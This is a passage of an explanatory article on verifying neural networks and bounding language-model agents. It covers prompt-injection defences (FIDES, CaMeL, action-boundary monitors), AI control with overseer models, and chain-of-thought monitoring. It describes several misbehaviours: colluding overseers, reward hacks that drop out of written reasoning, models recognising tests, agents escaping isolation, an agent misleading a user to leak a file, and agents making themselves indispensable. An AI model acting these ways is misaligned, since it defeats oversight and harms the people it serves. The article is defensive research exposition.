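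Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 verification problems. In the original work, some took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes for each problem. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

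These results cover encounters with one other aircraft, so they don't rule out near-collisions among three aircraft, like the one in Mehmood and colleagues' simulations.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track. The table gives the best result on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
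| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not listed | 38 of 60 |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because the last two benchmarks include questions chosen to be hard. But size alone clearly doesn't decide whether a proof succeeds. The image generators are large, yet only five numbers vary in each question, whereas a photograph has thousands.

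Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One classifier in the last row learned to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. It labels 57% of test images correctly, and for 35% of test images α,β-CROWN could prove that no such change alters the correct label. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same images correctly. The competition's object detector is also far from adequate for a self-driving car, since it works on images 52 pixels square and uses a much smaller network than the original.

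A developer who relies on such a proof also relies on the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that another program can check. A small proof checker could then replace the verifier in the trusted core, as one does for AI-written proofs about software.

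### Learned monitors with proofs

The safety certificates in the table are learned monitors. Each is a network that defines a recoverable set, and the verifier must prove that this set contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves it. The proof covers every permitted state. The best tools proved six of the 12 certificates correct and refuted the other six.

A switching rule can therefore be a neural network and still be verified. In these examples, though, the state is only two to six numbers, and the verification problem includes equations for how the system moves. The proof assumes that these equations match the real machine and that the sensors report the state correctly.

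When the input is an image or a sentence, researchers need another way to say which inputs the proof should cover. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns small networks that could filter messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when someone asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate misspelled and reworded versions of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right label to every point in the box.

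The proof covers infinitely many points, but a new wording may fall outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is also unverified, so it stays in the trusted core. Proofs that use the image generators in the table depend on those generators in a similar way. The generators produce pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that another network estimates this distance correctly. Such a proof doesn't cover real scenes that the generator can't produce.

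### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tests and proofs cover only certain inputs, so a designer may add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The detector scores each input and raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Less familiar inputs should score higher. The score might measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from its features for the training examples.

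Designers can limit false alarms without knowing how the score works. Suppose they score 999 familiar inputs that they didn't use for training, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new familiar input from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

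Even a false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high. At that rate, a detector that checks one image per second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm per 100 hours of driving, the designers would need a rate of 1 in 360,000 and at least 359,999 familiar inputs to set the threshold.

Designers can't limit a detector's missed alarms the way they limit its false alarms, because that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually test detectors on images from another collection and measure how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one. A high result shows that the detector can tell those two collections apart, but a flooded road or a new kind of vehicle may be much harder to distinguish from the training data.

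Proofs don't fill this gap yet. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns "distribution shift", but its 72 questions are about whether a classifier still recognises handwritten digits after another network has slanted them, not whether a detector would raise an alarm. Proving that a detector always raises an alarm on unfamiliar inputs would require an exact description of all such inputs, the kind of specification designers lacked in the first place.

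A familiar input can also lead to a dangerous decision. The Waymo cars in the first school-bus recall had already begun to yield to the bus when their software wrongly determined that they were blocking it. A detector that checked only for unusual images would probably not have raised an alarm.

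## Limiting what a language-model agent can do, whatever the model outputs

A driverless car's monitor has to interpret camera images before it can judge a trajectory. The software around a language-model agent often has an easier job, because the agent acts by writing structured requests. When someone asks an agent to email a report to the finance team, the model writes a request that specifies the email tool, the recipient and the text. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes its final answer.

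Ordinary software can check a recipient against a list of addresses without understanding the message. Designers can therefore try to keep the model out of the trusted core, much as the simplex architecture does with a learned controller. They put the checks at the action boundary, the interface through which everything the agent does to the outside world is supposed to pass.

One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can't rule this out. The model reads the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream proves who wrote which part, so the model can't distinguish an exact imitation of the user's text from the real thing. The argument doesn't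 show that attacks on well-trained models often succeed, but it does explain why designers want software outside the model to decide which of the model's requests to allow.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a forbidden one. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

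- Each run of the program satisfies or violates the policy by itself, whatever might have happened in other runs.
- Once a run has violated the policy, no later step can put that right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Each requires that some bad thing never happens. The monitor can enforce such a policy only if it can stop the bad thing in time.

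| Policy | Can such a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The program never opens a file without permission | Yes |
| The program never sends a message after reading a file | Yes |
| Nobody can infer a secret from the program's public behaviour | No: this depends partly on what the program would do in other runs |
| Every user eventually gets access to the printer | No: however long the wait so far, access could still come |
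| No user waits more than 100 program steps | Yes: the monitor can halt the program first |
| No user waits more than ten seconds | No: the monitor can't halt the clock |

To enforce the rule about messages and files, the monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It lets messages through until the first read, then blocks any attempt to send one. The monitor must recognise every such attempt, which is hard because some ways of sending messages may be, as Schneider warns, "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

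Blocking more actions never violates a policy of this kind, so a monitor that blocks every action enforces all such policies. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver it.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, had asked whether a small trusted kernel, which security engineers use to protect data, could also keep machines safe. The conclusion was that a kernel can guarantee that certain "faults of commission" won't occur. These are harmful actions, as opposed to failures to do something necessary. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's two conditions. The kernel must control everything that the safety rule P refers to, and P must hold after any sequence of operations by any part of the system:

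∀α ∈ op*: P(α),

where op* is the set of all such sequences.

Ammann applied this to traffic lights, where one rule is that at least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. The kernel refuses any change that would break the rule, whatever the rest of the controller requests. A controller that kept every light red forever would also satisfy this rule.

The same example shows why the kernel's information matters. Suppose a junction needs four seconds of yellow and then two seconds of red in all directions before the cross traffic gets a green light. A hardware unit at the controller's output checks only a general minimum of 2.6 seconds, so it would accept a change after five seconds. A kernel inside the controller has the settings for this junction, so it would reject that change.

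A monitor that can also insert its own actions can enforce somewhat more than Schneider's monitor. In a car, for example, the fallback can brake. A monitor can also stop an agent from sending a report to the wrong person, but no verified program can write a good quarterly report when the model fails to. For most office work, doing nothing is safe, so this limitation only makes the agent less useful, but it matters more if the agent's job is to warn someone about a fire.

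### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove limits on an agent without assuming anything about its model. They verify the agent framework, the software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. Their method works like this:

1. The designer defines a type called Action, which lists every kind of request the framework accepts.
2. In the proof, a procedure with no code stands in for the model. It may return any value of type Action at any step, so the proof has to cover whatever a confused or hostile model might request.
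3. An abstract machine describes how the framework should respond. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) states which steps are permitted, where s is the state before the step, a is the requested action, e is the effect on the outside world and s′ is the state afterwards. A rejected request has the effect "nothing".
4. A proof shows that every step of the abstract machine satisfies the policy, for every sequence of actions.
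5. A refinement proof connects a detailed model of the framework to the abstract machine. The two start in matching states. Whenever the detailed model takes a step, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching effect and end in a matching state. If the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one.
6. A compiler turns the verified program into Python.

By induction, every run of the detailed model, however long, matches a permitted run of the abstract machine. The argument for the recoverable set is similar and also holds for any command the learned controller might give. A program called Dafny checks the proofs.

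Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. The researchers tested one agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, in a total of four runs. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's program.

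These times show that checking is fast for a very small framework. Moon and Varshney leave open whether the method will scale to commercial frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

Several things remain in the trusted core:

- the policy itself;
- the definitions of which detailed states and effects match which abstract ones;
- the code that turns the model's text into a value of type Action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
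- the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework.

The operating system and the hardware are outside the proof as well, as they are for most verified software.

The rule about files shows how much depends on the policy's exact wording. The theorem guarantees that every path the agent reads starts with the name of the workspace folder. But a path can start with that name and then use `..`, which means "go up one folder", to lead outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, the agent can read files outside its workspace without violating the theorem.

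Moon and Varshney emphasise that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions. But a more capable model might be better at finding a gap in the policy, a way around the framework or a harmful use of a permitted action.

### A rule that passed every check and meant nothing

Because AI models wrote the specifications, Moon and Varshney needed a way to detect empty ones. They used three automatic checks:

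- **Resolution:** Dafny must be able to read the specification and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** If someone removes most of the content from the proof, verification must fail.
- **Discrimination:** If someone adds a plausible mistake to the proof, verification must fail.

They also kept the model that wrote the safety rules from seeing the framework's code. A model that sees the code might write rules that just describe what the code does, and such rules would forbid nothing. They tested this precaution by running the process with and without it.

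The document-retrieval agent's important action was reading documents, and it was supposed to read only those on an approved list. But the standard template for safety rules had only a list of tool calls and a list of permitted tools, with no place for documents.

The model that couldn't see the code adapted the template by treating each document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the permitted list" meant that the agent read only approved documents. The model that could see the code correctly distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The rule was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and it didn't limit which documents the agent could read.

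Both versions passed all three checks. The checks altered other parts of the proof, and verification failed as it should, but none tested whether the rule about tools ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule has at least one reachable case. This would catch an empty list, but not a rule that applies to the wrong things.

### An agent that may email only listed addresses

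Suppose a company lets an agent send email, but only to addresses on a list L. The software at the boundary checks each request and sends the message only if the recipient is on L. The table shows how it handles several requests.

| What the model does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Emails the correct report to the finance team | The message goes out |
| Emails the report to an unlisted address | The software blocks it |
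| Tells the finance team, falsely, that a supplier has a new bank account | The message goes out |
| Emails salary data to a listed colleague who shouldn't see it | The message goes out |
| Never sends the report | Nothing happens, and the policy holds |

No email request from the agent can deliver a message to an unlisted address, even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. This guarantee requires that the list is correct, that the agent can't change it, and that the check covers every field that can name a recipient, including blind copy. A message may still end up elsewhere if a listed colleague's account forwards mail automatically.

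The rule checks only the recipient, so it allows the false message about the bank account just as it would allow a true one to the same address. Bhattarai and Vu likewise distinguish authorisation from overall safety, because a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content.

A designer could narrow the gap by requiring any account number in a message to match the company's supplier records. This works for facts that trusted software already stores in a form it can compare, but a person or model would have to judge a claim such as "the client is happy with the delay".

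Now suppose the developers add a tool that runs any shell command, a text command that controls the computer. The agent could use it to start another email program, or write its own program to contact a mail server. The software at the boundary would record the effect as "ran a command", not as an email. The theorem about email requests would still be true, but the company could no longer use it to determine where messages can go.

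Blocking commands that contain the word "mail" wouldn't help much, because a program can do the same thing under another name. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", so the agent is only as limited as the shell. The company could run the shell on a machine with no network connection, but whatever isolates that machine would then be part of the trusted core, because the guarantee would depend on it.

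### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

The list of addresses doesn't stop the agent from reading a confidential file and emailing it to a listed person outside the company, because each action is permitted on its own. The monitor in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore keeps a record of the session and rejects requests that would complete a prohibited combination, much like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file.

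Muruaga tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains hidden instructions. Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the boundary would not depend on how well a particular model resists those instructions.

Attacks that tried to send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the monitor, depending on the type of task, and never with it. For other harms, which don't need a combination of actions, a second check compared each request with a task description declared in advance. This check reduced the success rate of attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate data from 90.5% to 12.1%.

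The monitor prohibits the combinations of actions those attacks needed, so it is less surprising that none succeeded. The proof covers only combinations that have been listed. The checks also blocked legitimate work, and agents completed 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks in two settings. A rule against reading and then sending blocks both an agent that steals a file and one that emails the report its user asked for.

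### Tracking where data came from

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, which makes this distinction by attaching two labels to every piece of data (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. The result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

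Before each tool call, FIDES can check two policies. A call with serious consequences must come from trusted data only, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Applied to an ordinary agent, these rules would block a lot of useful work. Once the model has read a single untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, to be sent to the user's manager:

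1. The planning model, which has read only the user's request, asks for the emails.
2. FIDES stores them in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable.
4. The planning model asks to send the contents of that variable to the manager.
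5. FIDES checks the request. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted text, so the message may go out even though its body is untrusted.

If one of the emails contains the instruction "send everything to this address", the planning model never reads it. The quarantined model reads it but can't send anything. FIDES keeps untrusted text from authorising the message to the manager, but the message can still contain a false summary written by the quarantined model.

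Costa and colleagues trust the language models, the user's instructions and the tool descriptions. A request therefore counts as "trusted" if no untrusted text influenced it, even if it is harmful. The rule about trusted sources would not stop a planning model that had harmful goals, whereas Moon and Varshney's theorem covers such a model. The labels must also be right. If FIDES labels a company wiki as trusted but anyone can edit it, an attacker can write instructions there.

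FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one place to another, so someone who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something secret. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read secret data. Schneider's result also explains why a monitor can't enforce the absence of all such inferences exactly.

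### Tasks that need untrusted text to have some influence

In some tasks, an agent's decisions have to depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contains, as in forwarding the latest three emails. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data-independent, because the right actions depend on what the list contains. If other people can add items to the list, the agent must either ignore those items or let those people influence what it does.

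As a compromise, FIDES limits how much influence untrusted text has. The planning model can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", for example on whether an email proposes a meeting. A policy may then let the answer affect a serious action. An attacker who controls the email can choose the answer but can't supply a new instruction. The limit weakens with repeated queries, since ten answers can select one of 1,024 outcomes. The designer also has to make sure that either answer leads to an acceptable outcome.

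CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model writes a program for the task before seeing any tool output. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before tool calls. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes it, a quarantined model turns untrusted text into structured values that the program can use.

Writing the program first has practical drawbacks. The privileged model needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, because the program has to extract the right parts. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo leave this out, and CaMeL needs the missing details to complete a reasonable number of tasks. Developers can add them with modest effort, once for each set of tools. In ToolFence's tests, CaMeL was also much slower than defences that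 only filter text or change the prompt.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planning model wasn't enough by itself.

| Comparison with a basic agent | Effect of FIDES on completed tasks |
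|---|---|
| Policy checks on, GPT-4o | 8% more |
| Policy checks on, o1 | 16% more |
| Policy checks off | 6.3% fewer |

The first two rows show gains because policy checks block a basic agent so often. The last row shows a loss because handling variables and quarantined answers makes planning harder. No row compares a fully protected agent with an unprotected one, which a company would want to see before adopting the system. Microsoft has since made FIDES available to developers in its Agent Framework, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

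The evidence for CaMeL is harder to interpret. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it alongside DRIFT, another defence that restricts an agent's actions. Across several models, attacks on agents with these defences succeeded 0% to 6.4% of the time, compared with about half the time in one test of an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. Without an attack, the protected agents completed 26% to 67% of their tasks, and the unprotected Gemini agent completed 63%. The wide range reflects differences between the models as well as the defences, so it doesn't show how much CaMeL itself reduces task completion. It does suggest that developers should measure that reduction with the model their agent will use.

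Defences that only change the prompt are simpler, but they still depend on the model's response. When *CapLite* (2026) tested one that repeats the user's request to the model, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded.

A perfect score on AgentDojo also doesn't prove that a system resists all attacks, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks and its policies suit its own tasks. A better reason to expect FIDES to resist new attacks is that its checks don't depend on recognising them, though this applies only to outcomes that the policies forbid.

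### Does every effect cross the boundary?

All of these guarantees assume that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Anderson required the same of the reference monitor, which must always be invoked. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity and list ways it can fail. For example, the agent's code might open a file or network connection directly, or exploit a flaw in the operating system. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gave ordinary programs administrator rights and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems.

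The assumption can also fail even if the software has no flaws, because an action that looks like reading may send information. To open a web page, the agent sends the page's address to a server. If the agent can choose any address, it can include part of a confidential file in the address, and whoever runs the server can record it. The data would then leave the company without breaking the rule about listed email addresses. Costa and colleagues allow for this by assuming that an attacker may observe a tool's arguments and effects. To prevent leaks, a designer has to apply the policy to searches and downloads as well as to messages.

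A check on an agent can also fail if the agent can interfere with the checking software. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use secure hardware to prove to a user that a specific checking program ran before an agent's answer. Users can then detect a developer who skips the check or alters its code. But if the agent can run arbitrary commands in the same protected area, it may be able to bypass the check while the hardware still reports the right program. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only text prompts there, not executable code.

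Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, treats the whole agent framework as potentially compromised and places the checks where requests reach the tools. Moon and Varshney instead make the framework trustworthy by proving properties of its behaviour, but their approach requires that nothing can alter the framework while it runs. Errico's approach does not need that assumption, but its checks must cover every route to every tool.

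Testers can look for missed routes by replacing the model with a program that tries to get around the boundary. DARPA's attackers did something similar from inside the helicopter's Linux partition. Muruaga's method is a weaker test because the inserted requests still go through the monitor. It shows whether the monitor rejects them, but not whether an agent could avoid the monitor.

The agent's answer to its user is a hard route to close because the agent needs it to be useful. Costa and colleagues don't normally apply policy checks to this answer, although their design allows this. Suppose the agent can't email a file to an unlisted address, so it tells the user that the auditors urgently need it sent there. If the user believes this and sends the file, it leaves the company without the agent making a forbidden request.

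## Language models that oversee other language models

Rules that check the form of a request can't catch harm that depends on its meaning. An agent that is allowed to edit a company's software can add a few lines that look like routine maintenance but copy customers' passwords into a log. A rule can limit which files the agent edits, but a reviewer has to understand the new lines to recognize the harm.

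People can oversee agents, but they can't check everything an agent produces. Researchers at OpenAI warned in *CoT Monitoring* that manual checks are unlikely to scale as agents' outputs become more complex and more people use them. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs a minute to review each one, the company needs about 2,100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Developers therefore use a second language model as the overseer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that AI monitors can work at this scale and still apply the flexible judgement that used to require a person.

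To save money, developers can arrange the review in stages. A cheap model reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one, which passes the worst to people. If the cheap model passes on 1% of the million actions and the capable one passes on 2% of those, people receive 200 cases a day. But every stage can dismiss a real problem. If the three stages catch 95%, 90% and 90% of the harmful actions that reach them, the system catches 77% overall. The first stage should therefore err on the side of flagging too much.

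### What "trusted" means in AI control

AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned. Shah and colleagues call a model misaligned if it knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. Researchers call a model trusted if they are confident that it isn't misaligned, and untrusted if they can't rule out misalignment. In a typical design, a weaker trusted model reviews a stronger untrusted one.

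In engineering, a trusted part is one that the safety claim relies on. A "trusted model" is instead closer to trustworthy in one respect, because there is evidence that it won't deliberately hide harm, although it may still miss it. Researchers also study "untrusted monitoring", in which the overseer may be misaligned. If a safety claim depends on that overseer's verdicts, the overseer belongs to the trusted core even though it is called "untrusted".

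The evidence that an overseer model can be trusted usually comes from tests showing that its abilities are limited. Developers can test how much a model knows about its own situation and how well it plans strategically. A model that does badly at both is probably unable to cooperate with another model in a deception. This evidence is much weaker than a proof about an agent framework, which covers every output a model could produce. Limits on an agent's actions also keep working when the overseer fails, so they remain useful against any harm that a rule can describe.

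### The argument for relying on an overseer

The safety claim is that if an agent attempts something harmful, the overseer will catch it in time for the system to stop it. It rests on five premises:

1. The overseer isn't working against its operators.
2. It is able enough to notice the harm.
3. Its errors aren't the same as those of the model it reviews.
4. The evidence it receives is genuine.
5. Its verdict comes before the harm.

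### An overseer that stays silent

A misaligned overseer could let harm through by not reporting it, which Shah and colleagues call collusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the alignment of overseer AIs "is itself unverified" and describes this as a core research gap. The problem grows as companies use AI for more of their own research, including safety oversight.

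An overseer has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent because it usually produces only verdicts. Developers can also choose an overseer from the previous generation of models, which they have already tried to align. This helps if they succeeded. But one purpose of monitoring is to limit the damage if alignment has failed, and developers who take that possibility seriously can't assume that alignment worked one generation earlier. The simplest remedy Shah and colleagues offer is to use overseers that are incapable of colluding.

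The best safeguard for more capable overseers is to test them with planted cases. An overseer can protect a harmful behaviour only if it reliably fails to flag it. If it has an independent one-half chance of flagging each attempt, the chance that five attempts all get through is about 3%. Developers can therefore alter real records slightly so that they contain something harmful, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many of the altered records the overseer flags. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 300 such cases supports a miss rate below 1 in 100.

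This reply is weaker when a single attempt can do the damage, because an overseer that flags half of all attempts still misses the other half. The test is also informative only if the overseer can't distinguish planted cases from real ones. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its report drawing on 25 expert interviews, warns that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Planted cases may therefore give the least assurance about the most capable overseers.

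### Weak enough to trust, strong enough to judge

A less capable overseer is easier to trust but worse at oversight. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to a person judging a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The person can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder. Judging becomes harder as the gap in ability widens.

| Overseer | Reason to trust it | Main weakness |
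|---|---|---|
| A much weaker model | Tests suggest that it can't plan a deception | It may not understand the agent's work |
| The previous generation | Its developers have already tested and used it | It may have a misalignment that they missed |
| Another copy of the agent | None beyond the reasons for trusting the agent | It may share the agent's aims and mistakes |
| A person | Nobody has trained the person alongside the agent | Reviewing every action takes too long |

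Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A weak model can notice that an agent has deleted the backups even if it couldn't have written the software they protect. Such checks can catch blatant harm, but not a subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code.

The overseer can ask a stronger model or a person for help with harder cases, but it must recognise which cases are too hard for it. Shah and colleagues call language models "spotty" at reporting their own uncertainty. The agent may also adapt its behaviour because it is under review, and standard methods for estimating uncertainty often assume that the environment doesn't react in this way.

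Another option is debate, in which two copies of the strong model each try to point out flaws in the other's output and the weak judge decides between them. The judge only has to follow an explanation of a flaw, not find it, much as a monitor in a driverless car can check a certificate it couldn't have produced. The method fails if both copies overlook the flaw or if a false but persuasive criticism convinces the judge. The Singapore Consensus still lists better debate methods as a research frontier, along with ways for people and relatively trusted weaker systems to monitor smarter untrusted ones.

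There may be no overseer that is both safe to rely on and able to judge the most capable agents. The gap in capability between overseer and agent is manageable if each model is only slightly more capable than the one that reviews it. Shah and colleagues assume that a given increase in computing power and research effort will not produce a large jump in capabilities. If that assumption is wrong, tests of the previous overseer are weak evidence of how well it will judge the new model.

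### Using the same judge twice

Leading language models often make the same mistakes, so an overseer may approve an action for the same bad reason that the agent proposed it. Training can make this worse. Many developers train an agent with a judge, another model that scores its outputs. Suppose the judge recognises nine out of ten kinds of harmful behaviour, and training removes all nine. The agent is now much safer, but the same judge would catch none of the remaining harmful behaviour if it monitored the agent in use.

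Shah and colleagues therefore recommend that monitoring use methods as unrelated as possible to those used in training. For example, a developer could keep tools that read a model's internal activations out of training and use them only to check the finished model. Developers who compare several versions of a model may still pick the one that triggers the fewest alarms, and that version may simply hide its behaviour better. Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor.

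### Evidence that the agent writes itself

An overseer can examine a model's internal activations, actions, messages to other agents and chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they act. The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In experiments that Shah and colleagues cite, monitors that read the chain of thought were much better at detecting reward hacking than monitors that saw only actions. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

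The objection is that the agent writes this evidence, and training can change what it writes without improving what it does. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
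|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who measured hacking by counting the wording would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. An overseer that caught every openly discussed hack and no others would have caught 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

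In a comparable run without visible reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the main run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't show how much a released model leaves unsaid. They also don't show that the model in this run intended to hide anything, because a penalty on certain words is enough to make those words rarer.

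Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the company's second such incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, warns that training models to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach them to mislead.

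Developers can respond by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google follows this policy. Avoiding these penalties removes only one cause of the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training on text and some changes to a model's architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Future models might also reason entirely in their internal states, leaving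 no written reasoning to monitor. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

A stronger safeguard is to give the overseer evidence that the agent can't alter. The software that carries out the agent's requests can log each request and its result. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the overseer can check the log to see whether the agent ran them. The log is genuine as long as the agent can't write to it, but it rarely shows why the agent acted. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring agents and blocking their actions will be enough to prevent harm.

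### A verdict that comes in time

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor that reviewed each session after it had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can reveal that an agent keeps breaking the rules, and the developer can then retrain or withdraw it. But even an accurate verdict comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database during the session.

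Holding every action until the overseer has approved it slows the agent down. If an agent takes 400 actions in an hour and each review takes five seconds, the reviews add 33 minutes. A designer can instead hold only actions that would be hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If there are 20 of these, the delay is less than two minutes, and the overseer can review the other actions later.

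This works only if something reliably identifies the actions that are hard to undo. Ordinary software can do this for a payment tool, but not for a general shell command. A series of reversible steps can also lead to irreversible harm, for example if an agent gradually gives an outsider access to confidential files. Cases that go to a person take longer still, so the agent must be able to wait safely for an answer.

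Waiting isn't always safe. An agent that manages a power grid, for example, may have to keep making adjustments, and a simpler model may not be able to take over. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent planning future harm would have an incentive to make itself indispensable in this way. They suggest regular drills in which the fallback takes control, so that operators learn whether it works before they need it.

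## How to choose where the boundary goes

Designers can often protect the same machine in several ways, each with a different trusted core. Six steps help them choose between these cores:

1. State the property and the fault model.
2. Trace back from the actuators, or from the effects on the outside world, to everything that could violate the property.
3. Put the boundary where few outputs cross it and where something other than the learned component can check them.
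4. Write down every assumption behind the check.
5. Inject faults into the parts outside the boundary and see whether the property still holds.
6. Repeat the analysis after every change.

The car from the braking example illustrates the steps. It travels at 15 m/s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a delay of half a second, and then brakes at 6 m/s². Here it has a learned planner, learned perception, a learned monitor, a speed limiter and a classical lidar check like the one in Perception Simplex. The property is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle at least 0.75 metres tall. In the fault model, a learned component may produce any output at any time, but it can't alter other software or use up that software's processor time.

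### Tracing back from the wheels

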